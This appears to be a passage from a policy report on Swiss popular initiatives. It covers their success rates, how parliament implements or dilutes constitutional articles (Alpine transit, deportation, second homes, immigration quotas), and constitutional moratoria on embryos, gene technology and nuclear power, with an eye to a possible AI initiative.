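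Withdrawals also affect the success rate. If parliament accommodates the demands it finds reasonable, the initiatives that reach the ballot will tend to be the ones it finds extreme or badly designed. The 11% success rate among those is weak evidence of how voters would have treated the withdrawn ones.

The cash vote of 8 March 2026 shows that a committee can have influence even when it loses at the ballot. The initiative would have required the federal government to make sure that enough coins or banknotes were always available. It would also have required a vote of the people and the cantons before the franc could be replaced. Parliament offered a direct counter-proposal with two milder provisions, both already in federal acts: the Swiss currency is the franc, and the national bank guarantees the supply of cash. Voters rejected the initiative and accepted the counter-proposal.

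The Federal Statistical Office counts an initiative and its counter-proposal as a single vote, according to the notes to *Votations populaires* (2025). In a count of successful initiatives, the cash initiative is a failure. But without it, parliament would hardly have asked voters to move these two rules from ordinary law into the constitution, where they are now harder to change. Parliament did so to defeat the initiative's stronger text.

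A survey report on the March vote, published by Swissvotes, found broad agreement with the basic concern of the cash initiative. It concluded that the design of the proposed solution had mattered more than voters' awareness of a problem. The other two initiatives on the ballot also failed. Despite criticism of the broadcasting fee, an argument about solidarity persuaded voters across the political camps to reject cutting it to 200 francs a year. The climate fund initiative gained little support beyond the left. *Mobilising support for the SRG initiative and individual taxation* (Schena, 2026) reports turnout of 55.8%, well above the long-term average, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain these defeats.

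### What can the record predict for an AI initiative?

Swiss voters have never voted on an initiative about AI. Without polling on a particular text, the best starting estimate is that an AI initiative that reached the ballot would have a 10 to 20% chance of passing. The lower end reflects the whole record, and the upper end reflects recent years, when initiatives passed more often. For a campaign that has not yet collected its signatures, the historical figure is closer to 5%, although the campaign might also win a counter-proposal.

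These estimates average over very different initiatives. On the same day in March 2024, 58.2% of voters accepted the initiative for a 13th pension payment and 25.3% accepted one to raise the retirement age, according to the Federal Statistical Office. In June 2024, support for two initiatives on health costs and one on bodily integrity ranged from 26.3% to 44.5%. An initiative's subject, wording and opponents are evidently better guides to its result than the average.

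The table of accepted initiatives doesn't show whether specific bans do better than general mandates, because it leaves out the initiatives that failed. Voters have rejected many bans, including bans on synthetic pesticides in 2021 and on animal experiments in 2022. Specific bans may be common among the successes only because campaigners propose so many of them. To find out, someone would have to classify the more than 200 failures in the same way.

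The two accepted initiatives closest to AI regulation are the moratoria on nuclear power plants and on genetically modified organisms. Both set an end date, and voters accepted the nuclear moratorium on the same day in 1990 that they rejected a complete phase-out. This is some evidence that voters prefer a pause to a permanent ban on a new technology, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. A safer lesson from the cash vote is that public concern about AI would not by itself produce a majority for a strict text, especially if parliament offered a milder one.

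Campaigners are collecting signatures for a related proposal, the Internet Initiative, which calls for protecting fundamental rights and democracy in the digital space. They have until 3 September 2027 to collect 100,000, according to SwissCommunity, the information site for Swiss citizens abroad. If they collect enough and the authorities use all the time the law allows, voters may not decide on the initiative until the summer of 2032.

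## How firmly does a new constitutional article bind parliament and the courts?

A new constitutional article comes into force as soon as a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it, and only another national vote can remove it. But most articles have little effect until parliament passes an act to implement them, and Swiss courts must apply that act even if it departs from the constitution. Parliament can therefore weaken an article by a simple majority in each chamber.

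Parliament has used this freedom to very different degrees. Voters accepted a cap on second homes in 2012, and it applied to building permits from the day of the vote. They also accepted immigration quotas in 2014, but parliament has never introduced them.

### Why courts cannot overrule parliament

Article 190 of the constitution, in the translation on droit-bilingue.ch, requires the Federal Supreme Court and the other judicial authorities to apply federal acts and international law. It does not mention the constitution itself. Judges may examine whether a federal act is constitutional, and they sometimes criticise one in a ruling, but they still have to apply it.

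Suppose a constitutional article banned the police from using facial recognition in public places, but parliament's implementing act allowed it at railway stations. A commuter who sued would lose even if the court agreed that the act contradicts the article.

Article 190 does not protect cantonal laws, and it protects an ordinance only where a federal act authorised the departure from the constitution. It does protect treaties, which can give people a better argument in court than the constitution does. For example, the Federal Supreme Court has given the European Convention on Human Rights priority over federal acts that conflict with it. Article 189 also prevents people from challenging a decision of parliament or the government directly in the Federal Supreme Court, unless a law makes an exception.

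The usual defence of this arrangement is that voters, not judges, should control parliament. Reich's *Switzerland*, a review of the country's constitutional law, lists same-sex marriage and gun control among the issues the Swiss have settled by popular vote. Anyone who thinks an act is unconstitutional can collect 50,000 signatures against it. A proposal to give up Article 190 failed in parliament in 2012.

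This defence is weaker when the act implements an initiative. Voters who find the act too mild can reject it in an optional referendum, but then the old law, which is usually even milder, stays in force. To get a stricter rule, they need a new initiative, which takes several more years.

### Articles that apply at once and articles that wait

Some constitutional rules are directly applicable, which means that authorities and courts can decide cases on them without an implementing law. This depends mainly on whether the text is precise enough to settle a case. A ban that tells an official to refuse a permit may well be precise enough, but an instruction to parliament to regulate something is not. Many articles, including the new one on fireworks, have to wait for an implementing law because they give such an instruction or leave too much open.

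Direct applicability mostly matters before parliament legislates. Once parliament passes a federal act, Article 190 requires the courts to follow it. Campaigners who write a directly applicable text can make their rule work immediately, but they cannot stop parliament from adding exceptions later.

### Lorries through the Alps

The Alpine initiative aimed to protect mountain valleys from lorries travelling between northern and southern Europe. Voters accepted it on 20 February 1994 by about 950,000 votes to 880,000, according to the official gazette, Feuille fédérale (1994). The text, now Article 84, bars any increase in the capacity of transit roads in the Alps, except for bypasses that relieve towns. It also requires goods that cross the Alps from border to border to go by rail, with exceptions only where there is no alternative. A transitional clause, reproduced in the Alpen-Initiative's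 *Article on the protection of the Alps*, allowed ten years for the move to rail, until February 2004.

Parliament dealt with the roads within four months. The Assemblée fédérale's *Loi fédérale sur le transit routier dans la région alpine* (1994) lists the four routes the freeze covers: the San Bernardino, the Gotthard, the Simplon and the Great St Bernard. The freeze has largely held. When voters approved a second road tunnel at the Gotthard in February 2016, the law allowed only one lane of traffic in each direction, so that capacity would not grow. But because that condition is in a federal act, a later parliament could drop it, subject to the optional referendum, and the courts would have to accept the change.

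The move to rail was much harder, because no official could achieve it by refusing a permit. Treaties and European law also limited the choice of measures. In *Trafic de transit à travers les Alpes* (August 1994), the Federal Office of Justice advised the authorities to read the new article together with European law and to protect the Alps through general, non-discriminatory measures. Singling out foreign hauliers was therefore unpromising.

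Parliament and the government relied on financial measures instead. The Federal Office of Transport's *Transfer of transalpine freight traffic from road to rail* (2025) describes the main ones: a charge on all heavy lorries since 2001, subsidies for rail freight, and about 24 billion francs for new tunnels and better lines. Parliament also set a target in ordinary law to cut lorry journeys through the Swiss Alps from 1.4 million in 2000 to 650,000 a year. The current act required this within two years of the opening of the Gotthard rail tunnel, which meant by the end of 2018.

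This target differs from the constitutional text. Article 84 requires transit freight to go by rail and contains no number, while the statutory target covers every heavy lorry that crosses the Swiss Alps, including those on domestic journeys. Parliament replaced a near-ban on transit lorries with a ceiling on all heavy lorry crossings, and gave itself much more time.

Switzerland also missed the ceiling on lorry journeys through the Alps. The consultancy INFRAS, in its monitoring of freight traffic, counted 960,000 journeys in 2024, which was 310,000 above the target. That was 31.6% fewer than in 2000 but 4.8% more than in 2023. Swissinfo's *Switzerland misses transalpine freight targets* puts rail's share of freight through the Alps at 70.4% at the end of 2024, lower than two years before. The government mainly blames slow work on the railway lines leading to the tunnels, particularly in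 Germany. Lorry numbers did not change in 2025, according to stol.it's *Hotspot Brenner*. Rail transit through Switzerland fell by 8.7% that year, the news agency SDA reported in Südostschweiz's *Schienenanteil im Schweizer Güterverkehr erreicht neuen Tiefstand*. The government now wants to keep paying subsidies until 2035.

Still, the article has probably had an effect. The Federal Office of Transport estimates that about 800,000 more lorries a year would cross the Alps without the measures taken. That is the responsible agency's own estimate, but a comparison with Austria also suggests an effect. Over the past 25 years, lorry traffic has fallen by about a third on the Swiss routes and grown by half over the Brenner, where 2.37 million heavy lorries crossed in 2024. An Austrian transport association cited by stol.it attributes the difference partly to the higher Swiss charge. However, some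 lorries may have switched to the Brenner to avoid Switzerland, and Swiss voters had already approved the new rail tunnels in 1992, before the initiative passed. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the decline is due to Article 84.

### Deportation of foreign offenders

In November 2010, 53% of voters accepted an SVP initiative requiring the automatic deportation of foreigners convicted of certain crimes. The text lists offences including murder, rape, robbery, drug trafficking, burglary and the abuse of welfare benefits. It makes no exception for people who grew up in Switzerland. Parliament had five years to define the offences more precisely and could add others.

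The government had warned voters about the legal problems. Moeckli (2017) explains in *The Legal Limits of Popular Initiatives in Switzerland* that automatic deportation conflicts with the right to private and family life in human rights treaties that Switzerland has ratified. These treaties are not part of the small core of mandatory international law, so parliament had no grounds to declare the initiative invalid.

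In October 2012, the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the new article was not directly applicable. The case concerned a young Macedonian whose residence permit the canton of Thurgau had revoked after a drug conviction. The court said that parliament first had to reconcile the article with the treaties and with other parts of the constitution, such as the principle that state action must be proportionate. It added that it would have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights in any case.

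In July 2012, with more than three years of parliament's deadline left, the SVP began collecting signatures for a second initiative to enforce the first. It contained long lists of offences and was meant to be directly applicable. Some crimes would have led to deportation whatever the sentence. Others, such as simple assault, would have done so if the offender had another conviction from the previous ten years. The SVP was trying to write the implementing act itself, as a constitutional amendment, the only form available to citizens. Parliament let the initiative go to a vote after striking out one clause, which defined mandatory international law so narrowly that it conflicted with the ban on returning people to countries where they face persecution.

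Parliament passed its own act on 20 March 2015, eight months before the deadline. It requires criminal courts to deport foreigners for 5 to 15 years if they are convicted of any listed offence. But a hardship clause lets a court make an exception if deportation would cause serious personal hardship and the public interest does not outweigh the offender's interest in staying. Judges must give particular weight to the situation of foreigners born or raised in Switzerland.

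On 28 February 2016, 58.9% of voters rejected the enforcement initiative, and parliament's act took effect that October. The 2010 vote changed the law considerably, because judges now order deportation in many cases where they previously could not. But deportation is not automatic, although the initiative had demanded that it be. Article 190 requires courts to apply the hardship clause even though the constitution contains no such exception.

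### Second homes

The initiative against second homes left less room for interpretation. The new Article 75b limits second homes to 20% of a commune's housing units and 20% of its residential floor area. Helvetia Nostra, a conservation group, proposed the initiative to stop holiday apartments from spreading across the Alps. On 11 March 2012 it won 50.6% of the vote and 13½ of the 23 cantonal votes, according to *Bundesgesetz über Zweitwohnungen (Entwurf)* (Bundesamt für Raumentwicklung, 2013).

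Its transitional provisions included two fallback rules in case parliament was slow. If no act was in force within two years, the government had to regulate construction and sales by ordinance. Any permit for a second home granted from 1 January 2013 until the implementing rules took effect would be void.

The article did not define a second home, and many tourist communes were already above the 20% limit. The Swiss government's *Erläuterungen zur Umsetzung von Artikel 75b BV* therefore planned two steps, first an ordinance to settle the most urgent questions and then an act. The ordinance took effect on 1 January 2013. Although implementing rules now existed, the ordinance, in the text published by Kanton Uri, kept new permits void, with some exceptions, until an act replaced it.

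That left the second-home permits that communes granted between the vote and the end of 2012. Helvetia Nostra objected. One of its cases concerned an apartment building in Savognin, a ski resort in Graubünden, whose developer had applied for a permit two months after the vote. The Federal Supreme Court decided several of these disputes on 22 May 2013. In its leading ruling, it found that the cap applied directly from the day of the vote in communes above the 20% cap. Officials could see from the constitution alone that they had to refuse a permit for an ordinary new holiday home there. *Art. 75b und Art. 197 Ziff. 9 BV als Lehrstück der Verfassungsauslegung* (Roth 2015) treats the ruling as a textbook case of constitutional interpretation.

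Permits from 2012 were not automatically void, but a court had to cancel them if someone entitled to appeal did so in time. In many villages, few residents had a reason to appeal. In *139 II 271* (2013), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court classified the cap as a federal task that protects nature and the landscape, which gave environmental organisations the right to challenge permits. Without that ruling, much of the 2012 construction boom might have gone ahead illegally.

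The fallback rules also changed the bargaining in parliament. Without an act, most new second homes in tourist communes were illegal, so builders and mountain cantons needed legislation. In early 2015 the parties opposed to a strict law reached a compromise with the campaigners, who in return gave up on a referendum. The Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über Zweitwohnungen* (2015) applies in communes where second homes exceed 20% of all homes. It bans new ones in principle but allows, for example, apartments that owners rent to tourists under certain conditions. It also lets people turn existing main homes into second homes.

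Parliament later loosened the act. Since October 2024, owners who demolish and rebuild a home that predates the vote can make it up to 30% larger and divide it into additional apartments. It is debatable whether this is compatible with the 20% cap on second homes, but Article 190 requires courts to apply the act either way.

### Immigration quotas

The SVP's initiative against mass immigration passed on 9 February 2014 with 50.3% of the vote, a margin of 19,302 votes. Under the new Article 121a, as translated in Lawbrary's *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation*, Switzerland controls immigration autonomously and limits the number of residence permits through annual ceilings and quotas. The article also requires the authorities to take account of the country's economic interests and give Swiss citizens priority for jobs.

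The article clashed with Switzerland's 1999 agreement with the European Union, which lets EU citizens live in Switzerland if they have a job there. Six other agreements, mostly on trade and transport, would lapse if this one ended. In 2000, 67% of voters had approved all seven agreements. The initiative gave the government three years to renegotiate treaties that contradicted the new article, but it did not ask voters to cancel the agreements. If no implementing act was in force after three years, the government had to issue temporary rules by ordinance. The government therefore saw its tasks as amending the law on foreign nationals and renegotiating with the EU.

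One part of the article, a ban on new treaties that contradicted it, had an immediate effect. The government concluded that it could not sign an agreement extending free movement to Croatia, which had joined the EU in 2013. The EU responded by downgrading Switzerland's participation in its research programme. The two sides did not sign the Croatian agreement until March 2016.

The EU refused to negotiate on quotas. In November 2015 the Federal Supreme Court stated that the free movement agreement took priority over conflicting federal acts, so the courts might not have upheld quotas even if parliament had passed them.

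Parliament passed its act on 16 December 2016, less than two months before the deadline. The act contains no ceilings or quotas. Employers hiring for occupations with high unemployment must report vacancies to job centres before advertising them and invite suitable candidates the centres suggest, but they do not have to hire those candidates. The duty took effect in July 2018 for occupations with at least 8% unemployment, and the threshold has been 5% since 2020.

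The act departs further from the constitutional text here than in the other three cases. The SVP called it a betrayal of the voters. The deadline also passed without an act in force. The reporting duty began almost 17 months late, and the government did not introduce quotas by ordinance in the meantime. Under Article 189, nobody could take the government directly to the Federal Supreme Court over this failure.

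The SVP launched another initiative instead of demanding a referendum on the act. A referendum could only have removed the mild rule. The initiative, published in French as UDC's *Pour une immigration modérée (initiative de limitation)*, would have banned new commitments to free movement and ended the existing agreement. This time the choice was explicit, and 61.7% of voters rejected the initiative in September 2020.

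### What gave some texts more effect than others

Parts of the same article sometimes fared very differently, so it makes more sense to compare individual provisions than whole initiatives.

| Provision | Who had to act | Deadline | Fallback if parliament was late | Conflict with treaties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on Alpine road capacity (1994) | Road planners | None | None needed | Minor | Largely observed |
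| Alpine transit freight by rail (1994) | Parliament and government | 10 years | None | Some | Missed |
| Automatic deportation (2010) | Parliament, then criminal courts | 5 years | None | Serious | Enacted with a hardship clause |
| 20% cap on second homes (2012) | Permit authorities | 2 years | Ordinance; new permits void | None of note | Applied from the day of the vote, later loosened |
| Immigration quotas (2014) | Parliament and government | 3 years | Temporary ordinance | Serious | Not introduced |
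| Ban on conflicting new treaties (2014) | Government | None | None needed | Delayed an EU agreement | Observed for two years |

Precise wording clearly helped, but only where it gave particular officials a rule they could apply. A building inspector can work out whether a commune is above 20% and refuse the next permit, but nobody could use Article 84 to decide which of a million lorries to stop. The deportation text was also fairly precise, but the Federal Supreme Court declined to apply it directly because it conflicted with other obligations.

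Constitutional deadlines had little force on their own. The ten-year deadline for moving freight to rail ran out in February 2004 and nothing happened, because the constitution set no consequence for missing it. The transitional provision for the ban on face coverings (available on droit-bilingue.ch) required implementing legislation within two years of the March 2021 vote, but the law took effect only in January 2025.

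Whether a fallback rule puts pressure behind a deadline depends on who has to carry it out and whom it hurts. The second-homes rule voided permits automatically and hurt the people who wanted a milder regime. The immigration rule relied on the government to carry it out, but the government had opposed the initiative and did not want to break the treaties. An ordinance can work when there is no such obstacle. After voters accepted the initiative on executive pay in 2013, the government had one year to issue rules. It did so in time and kept them in force until revised company law replaced them in 2023.

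Treaty conflict is probably the best single explanation for the mildest results, but four initiatives are too few to separate it from other causes. The second-homes cap mainly hurt mountain cantons with little weight in the National Council, while immigration quotas threatened exporters across the country and were opposed by nearly every party except the SVP. Parliament might have implemented the cap more mildly if Zurich had had many holiday apartments.

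This suggests that the force of an AI article depends heavily on whom it addresses. The effect of an article instructing the government to "ensure that AI is safe" would depend almost entirely on the implementing act. A ban on police use of facial recognition could plausibly apply from the day of the vote, since it requires a public authority to refrain from something. A limit on what foreign companies may sell in Switzerland would resemble the immigration case if it conflicted with trade agreements, even if the campaigners worded it precisely.

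### Is weak implementation a safety valve or a breach of the vote?

Moeckli describes a dilemma for the authorities when voters approve an initiative that violates international law. Carrying it out in full creates a conflict within the legal system, while anything less creates a political conflict.

The case for mild implementation is strongest when voters have made two incompatible decisions. They approved free movement in 2000 and immigration quotas in 2014, without being asked whether to end free movement, so someone had to choose between the two. Parliament could also argue that it knew more in 2016 than voters had in 2014, because the EU had by then refused to renegotiate. More generally, the implementing act is the first chance to address cases that an initiative's drafters overlooked, such as an offender who was born in Switzerland and has never lived anywhere else.

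Critics answer that parliament had the chance to make these arguments before the vote, and lost. Requiring a double majority to pass an amendment makes little sense if a simple majority in parliament can then empty it of content. Every successful initiative also raises an awkward problem, because the parliament that would not pass the campaigners' rule writes the law implementing it. Its members face political pressure to respect the result, but no court can make them do so.

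Weak implementation can also lead to worse constitutional texts. If campaigners expect parliament to dilute a short article, they have a reason to write a long one, with lists and exceptions that are then hard to correct. The enforcement initiative was such a text. Voters may also become less careful if they think a yes vote will only send a signal and parliament will remove the most damaging parts.

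Later votes offer some evidence about what the public wanted. Voters rejected strict deportation rules in 2016. In November 2018, about two thirds rejected another SVP initiative, which would have given the constitution priority over most treaties, and in 2020 voters rejected ending free movement. These results make it difficult to claim that parliament was defying a stable majority, though they do not prove that people liked the milder laws, since each proposal went further than the article it was meant to defend. Parliament has a weaker excuse for how it handled the Alpine article. It chose a later deadline and a different target, and the delays on German railways explain only part of the shortfall.

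Switzerland could instead stop problematic initiatives before the vote, rather than soften them afterwards. In 2011 the government proposed that officials check each text against international law before signatures are collected and print a warning on the signature sheet. Moeckli supports the idea but doubts it would change much, citing evidence that most voters give little attention to the legal consequences of initiatives. He would prefer courts to decide whether an initiative is valid, because parliament tends to treat this legal question as a political one. He sees little chance of that reform, since most members of parliament do not want to give up or share this power.

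## What happened when Switzerland put technical rules in its constitution?

Swiss voters have written detailed rules about several technologies and products into the constitution. Four cases are old enough to show what became of such rules: absinthe (1908), nuclear power plants (1990), reproductive medicine (1992) and gene technology in farming (2005). Only one of these rules, a limit on the number of embryos doctors could create, clearly delayed a change that parliament wanted. The rules on nuclear power and farming expired on schedule, but parliament extended the farming rule by statute and later replaced the nuclear rule with a new ban.

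### The limit on embryos

In the 1980s about half of the cantons passed their own rules on reproductive medicine, because the federal government had no power to regulate it. In 1987 the magazine *Beobachter* launched a popular initiative against the misuse of reproductive and gene technology. The Federal Office of Public Health's *Legislative projects regarding reproductive medicine* reports that the government and parliament answered with a direct counter-proposal, which voters and cantons approved in 1992. The counter-proposal's rules on human reproduction are now in Article 119 of the constitution.

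Parliament's draft did much more than give the federal government the power to regulate the subject. Among other things, it restricted in vitro fertilisation, in which a doctor fertilises eggs in a laboratory and transfers the embryos to the woman's womb. Doctors could develop only as many embryos as they could implant immediately. According to a 2008 legal opinion by lawyers for the Swiss Confederation, the aim was to avoid surplus embryos as far as possible.

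The Reproductive Medicine Act, which took effect in 2001, limited each treatment cycle to three embryos and banned freezing embryos. Clinics could still freeze an egg that a sperm had entered if the two nuclei had not yet fused, because the act did not count it as an embryo.

The limit suited the medicine of the early 1990s, when doctors often transferred several embryos at once to improve the chance of pregnancy. According to the 2008 opinion, doctors had since widely switched to transferring only two embryos or even one, because multiple pregnancies are risky for mother and children. On a strict reading, the constitution therefore let doctors who followed this safer practice develop fewer embryos per attempt.

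Embryo testing made the problem much worse. Doctors take cells from an embryo a few days old and check them for a serious hereditary disease, so that they can transfer an embryo without it. This works well only if there are several embryos to choose from. If each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease gene from one partner, the chance that all of them have it is 12.5% with three embryos and 0.4% with eight. In practice the odds are worse, because some embryos stop developing before doctors can test them. And if more embryos are healthy than the woman can safely carry, doctors need to freeze the rest.

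The Reproductive Medicine Act banned embryo testing. Parliament could repeal that ban without amending the constitution, and in 2005 both chambers told the government to prepare a bill. The government's first draft, in 2009, tried to stay within the constitution's limit on the number of embryos. Many of those consulted thought testing would be unworkable with so few embryos, and in 2011 the government issued a second draft that included a constitutional amendment. Parliament passed the amendment and a revised act on 12 December 2014.

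On 14 June 2015, 61.9% of voters and a majority of the cantons accepted the amendment. The new wording allows no more embryos "than are required for medically-assisted reproduction" (droit-bilingue.ch). Opponents then demanded a referendum on the act, and 62.4% of voters approved the act in June 2016. According to an evaluation by the Federal Office of Public Health (Bundesamt für Gesundheit, 2024), testing became legal on 1 September 2017. Parliament had asked for the change twelve years earlier.

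The constitution added perhaps three of those years. The government lost about two on a draft that tried to work around the limit, and the extra national vote took as much as another year. The estimate is rough because the government might have written a cautious first draft anyway. The other nine years went on consultations, parliamentary debate, a referendum and new regulations, which a controversial change to the act would have needed in any case.

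Parliament could also have ignored the limit and passed an act that allowed testing, and the courts would have had to apply it. But it asked the voters first. This limit was binding because parliament treated it as binding, which it did not always do with the initiatives on immigration and lorry traffic.

The 2015 amendment removed the reference to immediate implantation and left the number of embryos to the act, which now allows up to twelve per cycle. Swissinfo reports that the government wants to relax this maximum too. This time parliament can do so by amending the act, subject to the optional referendum.

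### Egg donation and embryo donation

Article 4 of the Swiss Confederation's *Reproductive Medicine Act* (2017) bans egg and embryo donation in the same sentence: "Ovum and embryo donation and surrogate motherhood are prohibited." Article 119 of the constitution also bans embryo donation, but it does not mention egg donation. Parliament can therefore legalise egg donation by amending the act, but legalising embryo donation would also require a constitutional amendment.

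In egg donation, a woman receives another woman's egg, usually fertilised with sperm from the recipient's partner. In embryo donation, a couple receives an embryo made from other people's egg and sperm, typically one left over from another couple's treatment.

The main argument for allowing egg donation is equal treatment. Switzerland lets a couple use donated sperm if the man is infertile or might pass on a serious hereditary disease, but it doesn't let a couple use donated eggs if the woman has the same problem. Many couples who need donated eggs go abroad for treatment, according to a Bundesamt für Gesundheit factsheet on the planned reform.

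In 2021, a committee of the National Council proposed legalising egg donation for married couples, and parliament adopted the motion in 2022, according to the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences (SAMW, 2026). The government wants to go further and open both sperm and egg donation to unmarried couples. It planned to publish a draft for consultation by the end of 2026. Egg donation was still illegal in early December 2026.

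So far, reform of the statutory ban on egg donation has been no faster than reform of the constitutional limit on embryos. In both cases the government took about four years after parliament's motion to produce a draft for consultation (2005 to 2009 for embryo testing, 2022 to 2026 for egg donation). Embryo testing then took another eight years to become legal. Egg donation may well get through the remaining stages faster because it does not need a constitutional vote, but its opponents can still demand a referendum.

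Embryo donation has made even less progress. Parliament has never asked voters to lift the constitutional ban, and the planned revision of the act cannot lift it. Comparing the two treatments gives only weak evidence about the effect of the constitution, because they differ in other ways. Embryo donation has no legal male equivalent, so the argument from equal treatment does not apply to it in the same way. There were also few embryos to donate before September 2017, because the law discouraged doctors from creating surplus embryos and banned freezing them. The comparison therefore covers less than ten years.

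The constitutional ban on embryo donation may also complicate the reform of egg donation. If both partners are infertile, a doctor could fertilise a donated egg with donated sperm, which is known as double donation. The child would be genetically unrelated to both parents, as after an embryo donation, although no other couple would have given an embryo away. Article 119 does not define embryo donation. In an opinion on egg donation for the federal authorities, the law professor Rütsche examines separately whether double donation is compatible with the ban. Parliament will have to settle the question in the act unless it excludes double donation.

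### The pause on gene technology in farming

The campaigners for a ban on genetically modified crops chose a temporary rule. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters and every canton accepted a five-year moratorium. The official text, in the Chancellerie fédérale's *Arrêté fédéral concernant l’initiative populaire «pour des aliments produits sans manipulations génétiques»* (2006), provides that Swiss agriculture will not use genetically modified organisms for five years. In particular, it bans the import and sale of two things:

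- genetically modified plants, parts of plants and seeds that can reproduce and are meant for use in farming, horticulture or forestry;
- genetically modified animals meant for producing food or other agricultural products.

The moratorium took effect on the day of the vote. It did not ban imported food made from genetically modified crops, because processed food cannot reproduce in a field. The text is in Article 197, among the constitution's transitional provisions. The campaigners had asked for it to be number 2 of that article, but voters had filled numbers 2 to 6 with other provisions in 2004, so officials made it number 7.

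The constitutional moratorium expired on 27 November 2010, after five years. By then parliament had extended the ban until November 2013 in the Gene Technology Act, an ordinary law. It has since extended this statutory ban, which has now lasted sixteen years, to the end of 2017, 2021, 2025 and finally 2030.

Supporters of a pause usually want time to learn more about the risks, and Switzerland used its moratorium to do that. In 2012, a national research programme reported that genetically modified plants posed no greater risk to health or the environment than conventional ones. Parliament still extended the moratorium that December. Safety had never been the only issue, because many farmers valued being able to sell Swiss food as free of gene technology, and consumers remained sceptical.

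The latest extension had broad support. The National Council's science committee originally proposed only two more years, to the end of 2027, while the government prepared new rules on plant breeding. The government asked for five years, and Swissinfo reports that both chambers agreed, with no votes against the bill in the Council of States. The business federation economiesuisse opposed the longer period in *Gentech-Moratorium*, arguing that such a ban takes precaution too far and blocks innovation without clear scientific evidence of harm.

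### New breeding techniques

Genetic engineering changed during the moratorium. In 2005, genetic modification mostly meant inserting a gene, often from another species, at a place in the genome that scientists could not control precisely. Tools such as CRISPR-Cas9, developed from 2012, let breeders make small changes at a chosen place without leaving foreign genes in the plant. Some of these changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding or by chance. Swiss law still treats these plants as genetically modified, so the moratorium applies to them.

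Parliament has asked the government for a law that would approve such plants according to their risk. The government decided in 2024 to put the rules in a separate act and planned to send it to parliament in early 2026. The University of St. Gallen policy brief *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* describes the consultation draft as a cautious opening that stays close to the existing Gene Technology Act. It also argues that Switzerland must reconsider the moratorium itself, because evidence is increasingly firm that genetically modified plants are no riskier than conventional ones.

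The European Union has moved faster. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament adopted new rules that exempt some plants from the law on genetically modified organisms and reduce the risk assessment for others. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls them the most radical change to EU law on the subject in three decades. They will apply from July 2028. The Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of gene technology, warns that unlabelled products could then enter Swiss supply chains and that consumers, retailers and the authorities would be unable to recognise them, although Swiss law requires approval and labelling. Opponents of gene technology have launched another popular initiative.

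None of this delay comes directly from the constitution. Since 2010 parliament has been free to let the moratorium expire, but it has passed a new act to keep it each time it was due to end. The constitution may still have had an indirect effect. Members of parliament may have been reluctant to drop a rule that every canton had supported, and they knew that campaigners could try to put it back into the constitution.

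### The pause on nuclear power plants

After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, opponents of nuclear power launched two initiatives. One would have gradually shut down existing plants. The other, supported by about 200 organisations, called only for a ten-year pause in permits for new ones. Menzi (2010) explains in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* that the second was originally directed against a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, near Basel. The developers gave up that project before the vote, but the campaigners did not withdraw their initiative because two more plants, at Graben and Verbois, were still under discussion.

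The text barred the authorities for ten years from issuing any of the four permits a new plant needed: the general licence and the construction, commissioning and operating permits. A plant counted as new if it had not received its federal construction permit by 30 September 1986. The government warned that a pause would hold back nuclear development and cut Switzerland off from technical innovation.

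On 23 September 1990, voters accepted the moratorium by 946,077 votes to 789,209, with 19.5 of the 23 cantonal votes in favour (Bundesrat 1991). The phase-out initiative failed on the same day with 47.1% of the vote. In a survey after the vote, supporters of the moratorium cited the risks of nuclear power, but above all they wanted ten years to think and explore alternatives. The campaigners had encouraged this view by pointing out that Switzerland could return to nuclear power if it ran short of electricity.

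When Switzerland revised its whole constitution in 1999, it replaced the moratorium's ten-year period with an end date. The 2001 version of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Constitution* still contains the sentence barring new permits "until September 23, 2000", although it no longer had any effect. The moratorium expired without Parliament having to repeal it or voters having to decide on it again.

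In September 1999, supporters of the moratorium submitted another initiative, MoratoriumPlus, which proposed ten more years without permits for new nuclear plants. It would also have required a parliamentary decision, open to a referendum, before any plant could run for more than 40 years. The Bundesrat (2001) recommended rejecting both this initiative and another calling for a full phase-out, and proposed a new Nuclear Energy Act instead. In May 2003, 58.4% of voters rejected MoratoriumPlus. The new act allowed new plants, subject to an optional referendum on each general licence.

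For more than 17 years after the moratorium ended, Swiss law allowed new nuclear power plants, but nobody built one. Power companies applied for three general licences in 2008, and the government suspended the applications in March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident. This makes it hard to know what the moratorium achieved in the 1990s, because cost and local opposition might have been enough to prevent new plants.

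### The statutory ban and its possible end

After Fukushima, the government and parliament decided to phase out nuclear power, this time through an ordinary law. Article 12a of the Nuclear Energy Act forbids the government to issue general licences for new plants. Voters approved the package containing it in 2017, with 58.2% in favour, and the ban took effect on 1 January 2018 with no end date. Existing plants can run for as long as they are safe.

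Within a few years the government had changed its mind. UVEK, the Swiss energy ministry, lists the changes it sees since 2017 in its report on the reform, *Indirekter Gegenvorschlag (Änderung des Kernenergiegesetzes) zur Volksinitiative «Jederzeit Strom für alle»* (2024). Switzerland has committed to net-zero emissions by 2050, which rules out ordinary gas-fired power plants as a backup. Electric cars, heat pumps and population growth will increase electricity demand. The war in Ukraine has made energy imports less secure. Objections and technical problems are delaying many hydropower, wind and solar projects.

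Opponents of the ban had meanwhile launched their own initiative, "Stop the Blackout". Like every national initiative, it had to propose a constitutional amendment. Its text permits all climate-friendly ways of generating electricity but does not mention nuclear power. UVEK points out that a yes vote would not have lifted the ban directly, because parliament would still have had to amend the act and decide which technologies counted as climate-friendly. Putting the ban in a statute rather than the constitution therefore made it easier for parliament to repeal, but no easier for citizens.

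On 28 August 2024, the government decided to meet the campaigners' main demand with an indirect counter-proposal that simply deletes the ban. It sent the bill to parliament a year later. The Council of States approved it by 26 votes to 12 in March 2026, according to economiesuisse's *Facts beat polemics* (2026), and parliament passed it in the final vote on 19 June, less than two years after the government's decision.

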